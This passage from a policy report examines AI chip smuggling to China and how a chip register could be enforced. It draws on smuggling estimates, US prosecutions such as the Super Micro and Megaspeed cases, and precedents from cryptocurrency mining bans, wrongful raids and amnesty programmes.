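| 2025 | None | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
| Both years | None | 378,000 (191,000–1,012,000) | 466,000 (211,000–1,086,000) |

The estimates are fairly close, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method.

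Epoch AI estimated the number of chips smuggled into China in two ways. The first adds up the chips reported missing in indictments and news stories, then adjusts for false allegations and undetected smuggling, which gives a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents. The second multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells, which gives 700,000. Epoch AI's combined estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents is higher than its count of 466,000 chips because many of the smuggled chips were faster than an H100.

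The largest unknown is the share of smuggling that anyone notices. Assuming half of the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents in known cases reached China, the true total would be just under 190,000 if investigators had noticed 80% of all smuggling, and 1.5 million if they had noticed only 10%. Epoch AI's central guess, based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, is that they noticed 25%.

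Two cases, involving the server maker Super Micro and the data-centre company Megaspeed, account for almost 90% of the computing in Epoch AI's list. If the allegations in either case were badly wrong, the estimate would change a lot. Chinese police are unlikely to help establish whether they are true, because selling these chips inside China is legal.

### The American prosecutions

In November 2025 agents arrested four people in Florida, Alabama and California. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025), the four used a supposed property company in Tampa to buy chips and send them to China through Malaysia and Thailand. Prosecutors say 400 A100 chips reached China. Officers stopped two more shipments of 50 H200 chips and ten supercomputers with H100 chips.

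All four defendants are charged with conspiracy, smuggling and breaking export law, and two are also charged with money laundering. Each export violation carries a maximum sentence of 20 years. Epoch AI counts the 400 A100s as 126 H100-equivalents, about 0.02% of its central estimate for all smuggling.

The case prosecutors announced in March 2026 is more than a thousand times larger by that measure. The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes how a company in Southeast Asia bought $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use. Prosecutors say most of the servers went to China, including $510 million worth in a few weeks in spring 2025. They charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro; Ruei-Tsang Chang, who worked in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, a broker.

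When Super Micro's compliance team came to check the servers in August 2025, the defendants allegedly showed them thousands of non-working replicas. Prosecutors say the defendants also prepared some of the same replicas for a Commerce Department inspection. Inspectors who count boxes and read serial numbers can evidently miss this kind of fraud. A signal-timing check would be harder to pass, because a replica has no working chip to sign the reply.

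Sun pleaded guilty in October to four counts, including conspiracy to obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Liaw pleaded not guilty in April (Bloomberg, *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case*, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* gave 2 November as the date for Liaw's trial and September 2027 for Sun's sentencing. Chang is a fugitive. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro, which denies knowing about the scheme.

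The scheme allegedly began in October 2023, so almost four years will have passed by the time Sun is sentenced. An AI chip is useful for only about five years. Even a successful prosecution may come too late to stop anyone from using the chips, though it can discourage other smugglers.

The other cases are smaller but still involve a lot of hardware:

- Alan Hao Hsu of Texas admitted using his company to smuggle chips worth at least $160 million, according to TechRadar's *DoJ takes down sophisticated network smuggling $160m worth of AI chips* (2025).
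- Agents arrested three people in March 2026 over an order for 750 servers worth about $170 million (BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*).
- Greg Lui, a Californian computer dealer, was arrested in October over servers worth $300 million, according to NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*.

Actual sentences can be far below the maximum. Clough (2026) reports in *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme* that a court in California sentenced one smuggler in June to a year and a day in prison. One case is too few to show a pattern, and the largest cases have not reached sentencing.

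The government has also sent mixed messages about these exports. Hsu's shipments included H200s, and President Trump approved legal sales of that chip to China the same week prosecutors announced the case. A dealer who expects a ban to end soon may be less afraid to break it, and a jury may be harder to convince that the exports did harm.

### The Megaspeed investigation

Megaspeed, a Singapore company founded in 2023, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips in under three years. Nvidia's inspectors found equipment containing about 86,000, according to press reports cited by Epoch AI. The missing 50,000 are mostly newer chips, with the combined computing power of about 111,000 H100s. At half their rated speed, they could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in two and a half hours.

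The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. In June 2025 its agents visited the company with Singaporean officers and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed that month. The Justice Department later took over the criminal investigation but has announced no charges.

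Some of the gap may have an innocent explanation. Jensen Huang told a Senate committee on 3 December that customers often leave servers in their boxes for weeks or months. He also said Megaspeed had seemed unwilling to let Nvidia look in all of them, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). He accepted that smugglers had taken Nvidia's chips to China but said the company had found no proof against Megaspeed.

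Indonesian police searched Megaspeed's local subsidiary earlier this year at the FBI's request. The Straits Times' *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary* (2026) quotes an unnamed official who said the police found server racks that had apparently never been unpacked, but no chips. The official alleged that much of the hardware had gone on to China.

Singapore's police found too little evidence that Alice Huang had made false declarations about server purchases. They warned her for giving inaccurate information about her role in Megaspeed, and the government barred her from returning to Singapore. Head Topics' *US says Megaspeed probe began in 2024 over export control breaches* reports that Singapore is still investigating the company and six other people. Megaspeed says its business is lawful.

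On 23 November the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six affiliates on the Entity List, which means American firms need a licence to supply them. According to *US blacklists Megaspeed* (Stanciuc, 2026), officials usually refuse such licences, and listed firms struggle to get parts and updates. But Nvidia had already stopped supplying Megaspeed 17 months earlier. After about two years, with police from three countries involved, nobody has publicly established where the 50,000 chips are.

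### Singapore's law and America's small agency

In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly lying to suppliers about where servers worth about $390 million would end up. Prosecutors used fraud charges because Singapore does not generally enforce other countries' export controls. Such charges work if a buyer lies to a seller, but the police can do little about a buyer who only breaks an American rule that has no equivalent in Singaporean law.

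Tom's Hardware reports that prosecutors in Taiwan indicted nine people over smuggled Nvidia B300s after their own investigation. Such cooperation matters because most of the known schemes went through other countries in Asia.

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the main American agency enforcing these rules, is small for its job. It had a budget of $191 million in 2025 and fewer than 600 staff, who handle licences and enforcement for many kinds of sensitive exports. The servers in the Super Micro case were worth 13 times that budget. Congress raised the bureau's budget to $235 million for 2026. In 2025 the bureau had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia.

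The bureau checked about 1,500 foreign buyers in the 2023 financial year. An estimated 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide could power 100 H100s, the size that officials would reach by day 100 under Appendix D. Visiting each of them once at the bureau's current rate would take seven to 20 years. Other countries would share the work under a treaty, and many sites would need only a check of their records, but the programme would still need far more inspectors than the United States now has.

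Business Today quotes the government as replying to its critics that it has charged 17 people in six smuggling investigations under President Trump and raised export fines 18-fold compared with the Biden administration. Those numbers measure the agencies' activity, but officials would need a better estimate of total smuggling to know whether it has fallen.

### What happened when governments banned mining

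Cryptocurrency miners run specialised machines that, like AI clusters, use a lot of electricity and give off heat. Several governments have banned these machines or made their owners register, so those governments' experience is the nearest precedent for police work against undeclared computing.

China's government ordered Bitcoin miners to stop in 2021, and worldwide mining activity halved within about two months. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, which infers miners' locations from their internet addresses, recorded a fall in China's share of mining from 44% in May to zero in July. By September the share was back to 22%. The Centre's researchers thought that some miners had carried on throughout and temporarily hidden their locations.

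By October 2025 China had about 14% of the world's Bitcoin mining, according to the industry data service Hashrate Index. World mining had grown about sixfold since the ban, so Chinese miners were performing roughly twice as many calculations as before it. The ban quickly closed large, open sites and sent many companies abroad, but mining returned even though the government had very strong police powers.

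Since November 2024, Russia has required companies that mine cryptocurrency to join a tax-service register. Individuals are exempt if they use no more than 6,000 kilowatt-hours a month, enough to run about eight H100s with cooling. In mid-2025 a deputy finance minister said only about 30% of miners had registered. Registering exposed miners to tax, and the penalties for not registering were weak. At the end of 2025 the Justice Ministry proposed fines of up to 1.5 million roubles, with up to five years in prison for organised groups or very large profits.

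In Malaysia, cryptocurrency miners often steal their electricity. The main power company, Tenaga Nasional, found them doing so at 13,827 premises between 2020 and August 2025 and put its losses at 4.6 billion ringgit, about $1.1 billion. In 2021 police in Sarawak crushed 1,069 seized machines with a steamroller, and courts jailed six people for up to eight months. Such punishments do not seem to have deterred many others, judging by the number of premises found since then.

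Kuwait had more success. In April 2025 officials targeted Wafra, a district where they suspected cryptocurrency mining in about 100 homes, some of which used 20 times the normal amount of electricity. The district's consumption fell by 55% within a week. Kosovo banned mining in January 2022, during a power shortage, and police seized more than 300 machines within days. It helped that both campaigns covered a small territory. Neither result shows how much mining moved elsewhere or resumed later.

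### How AI differs from mining

Police often find cryptocurrency miners through unpaid or unusually large electricity bills. For many mining machines, electricity costs more than the hardware. Owners of AI chips have much less reason to steal power. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, an H100 and its cooling use about $880 of electricity a year, or $4,400 over five years, which is about 14% of the chip's price in 2025.

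Mining machines can also work alone, so an owner can spread them among many houses. Large training runs usually need fast links between many chips, so a hidden cluster is harder to spread out. This helps the police, but newer training methods are reducing that advantage.

Governments trying to stop cryptocurrency mining mostly left the machines on sale, so China's miners could always replace what they lost. A chip agreement would track new chips from the factory, so police would be dealing with a stock of untracked chips that was no longer growing. This difference is the strongest reason to think that rules on AI chips could work better than the mining bans did.

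But these rules may also have to work much better than Kuwait's. Kuwait wanted to prevent power cuts, so a 55% fall in electricity consumption was a success. A government trying to stop all large training runs would fail if it missed a single cluster of a few thousand chips. It would also have no public measure of how much computing remained. Anyone can estimate the world's Bitcoin mining from the public record of transactions, but a secret AI project leaves no such record.

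### Raids on the wrong people

In May 2021, police in England's West Midlands raided an industrial unit they believed was a cannabis farm. People had reported visitors at all hours, the building had unusual wiring and ventilation, and a police drone had detected a lot of heat. The officers found about 100 computers mining Bitcoin. The operators had bypassed the electricity meter, which was a crime, but mining itself is legal in Britain. If the operators had paid for their electricity, the police would have raided a lawful business.

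Similar clues have led police to people who had done nothing wrong. Alfonso Nguyen, who has a spinal injury and uses an electric wheelchair, is one of the customers who sued Sacramento's electricity company. He says sheriff's deputies came to his home twice because of his power use and accused him of growing cannabis.

Police who treated every purchase of AI chips as suspicious could wrongly suspect innocent buyers. Deputies in Kansas made this kind of mistake in 2012, when they raided the home of Robert and Adlynn Harte. A state trooper had seen Robert at a shop for indoor gardeners, and a field test had wrongly identified wet tea leaves in the couple's rubbish as cannabis. The deputies found tomato plants but no cannabis. The Hartes spent about $25,000 to get the records that explained the raid.

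A raid can ruin a small company even if it leads to no charges. In 1990 the US Secret Service searched Steve Jackson Games, a publisher in Austin, Texas, while investigating computer hackers. Agents took computers and the draft of a book that was about to go to print. The company, which had done nothing wrong, laid off about half its staff. In 1993 a judge awarded it just over $50,000 in damages, plus legal fees. An AI start-up that lost its only servers for months might go out of business before it could sue.

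### Bribes and favourites

Local officials can protect illegal sites. Xiao Yi, the Communist Party chief of Fuzhou in Jiangxi province, helped a mining company that ran more than 160,000 machines and used about a tenth of the city's electricity, and he had subordinates falsify statistics to conceal it. In 2023 a court sentenced him to life in prison for this and for taking bribes. Even a site this large can stay hidden if the local government alters the power records.

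Kazakhstan shows how enforcement can depend on who is in power. In March 2022 its financial police announced that 106 cryptocurrency mining sites had closed. They linked some of the sites to Bolat Nazarbayev, whose brother, the former president, had lost his remaining power two months earlier. The sites may well have been illegal, but their owners had faced less risk of enforcement while the family was in favour.

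The Megaspeed case has also raised suspicions of favouritism. Lau and colleagues cite a *New York Times* report that Commerce agents had been investigating the company for months when Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and that the case then went to the Justice Department. Commerce says it followed the proper procedure. According to Stanciuc, Treasury Secretary Bessent said four departments had wanted Megaspeed on the Entity List for months but "commerce has the pen". In a November letter, Senator Maria Cantwell accused Commerce of delaying despite repeated warnings (MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*).

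President Trump added to these suspicions during Huang's Senate testimony by posting that the investigation of Nvidia should be tough, but that Huang must be free to continue his work if it found nothing important. Huang told the senators that he had given $25 million towards the president's White House ballroom. Nobody has shown that the donation affected the case. But the owner of 20 chips could not expect a president to take an interest, and small companies will be reluctant to cooperate if the law seems more lenient towards the largest one.

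### Getting owners to declare their chips

Police can't search every building, so a register depends on most owners coming forward. Suppose a company has 20 H100s worth $625,000 and a 5% chance (an invented figure) each year of being caught if it hides them. On average, a fixed fine of $50,000 would cost the company $2,500 a year, and losing the chips would cost it about $31,000 a year. If the law also made the company rent space in a monitored data centre, the rent could easily be $40,000 a year, so even the threat of seizure might not be enough to make it register.

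The threat of prison is a stronger deterrent for people who care more about their freedom than about money, but it also gives an owner who has missed the deadline a reason to hide the chips for good. Criminal penalties also raise a legal problem in the United States. In *Haynes v. United States* (1968), the Supreme Court ruled that the government could not punish a man for failing to register an illegal gun when registering would have meant confessing to a crime. Congress then barred prosecutors from using gun registrations as evidence of earlier offences. A chip register that covered smuggled hardware would probably need a similar protection.

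Fines suit companies that keep accounts and expect to stay in business, provided the fines are large enough. In 2023 the hard-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for selling $1.1 billion of drives to Huawei without licences. A company might treat a penalty of that size as a cost of doing business if it thought it was unlikely to be caught. The Bureau of Industry and Security reduces fines for companies that report their own violations, which gives an executive who discovers one a reason to report it.

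A cloud company or chipmaker may fear losing its licence more than a fine, because it can't operate without a licence. Revoking the licence is therefore probably the best penalty for large declared sites, but it has no effect on someone who never applied for one.

Amnesties have worked well when people had reason to think they would soon be caught. In 2009 the Swiss bank UBS began giving American authorities the names of clients with secret accounts. The US tax agency then offered lower penalties and protection from prosecution to people who came forward. By 2018 about 56,000 taxpayers had used its disclosure programmes and paid $11.1 billion, while the agency had indicted 671 people for international tax crimes. The equivalent for chips would be for officials to collect sales records from Nvidia and its distributors, tell buyers that they have the records, and then open a short amnesty.

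Buying chips back would help owners who can't afford to move them, but the price is hard to set. Epoch AI notes that smuggled servers can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. A government that offered the 2025 price of about $31,000 for an H100 could be competing with smugglers who would pay $47,000 to $62,000, and a cap on new production would push the black-market price higher. Honest companies would probably sell to the government anyway, but dishonest ones would hand over their oldest chips and keep the rest.

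New Zealand bought back newly banned guns in 2019, after the Christchurch mosque shootings. Owners handed in or modified about 60,000, at a cost of about NZ$120 million. Because the country had no register of most of these guns, estimates of the original number ranged from 55,000 to 240,000, so the programme may have dealt with anywhere from a quarter to nearly all of them. Sales records would give a chip buyback a much better starting count, at least for chips that smugglers had not already moved.
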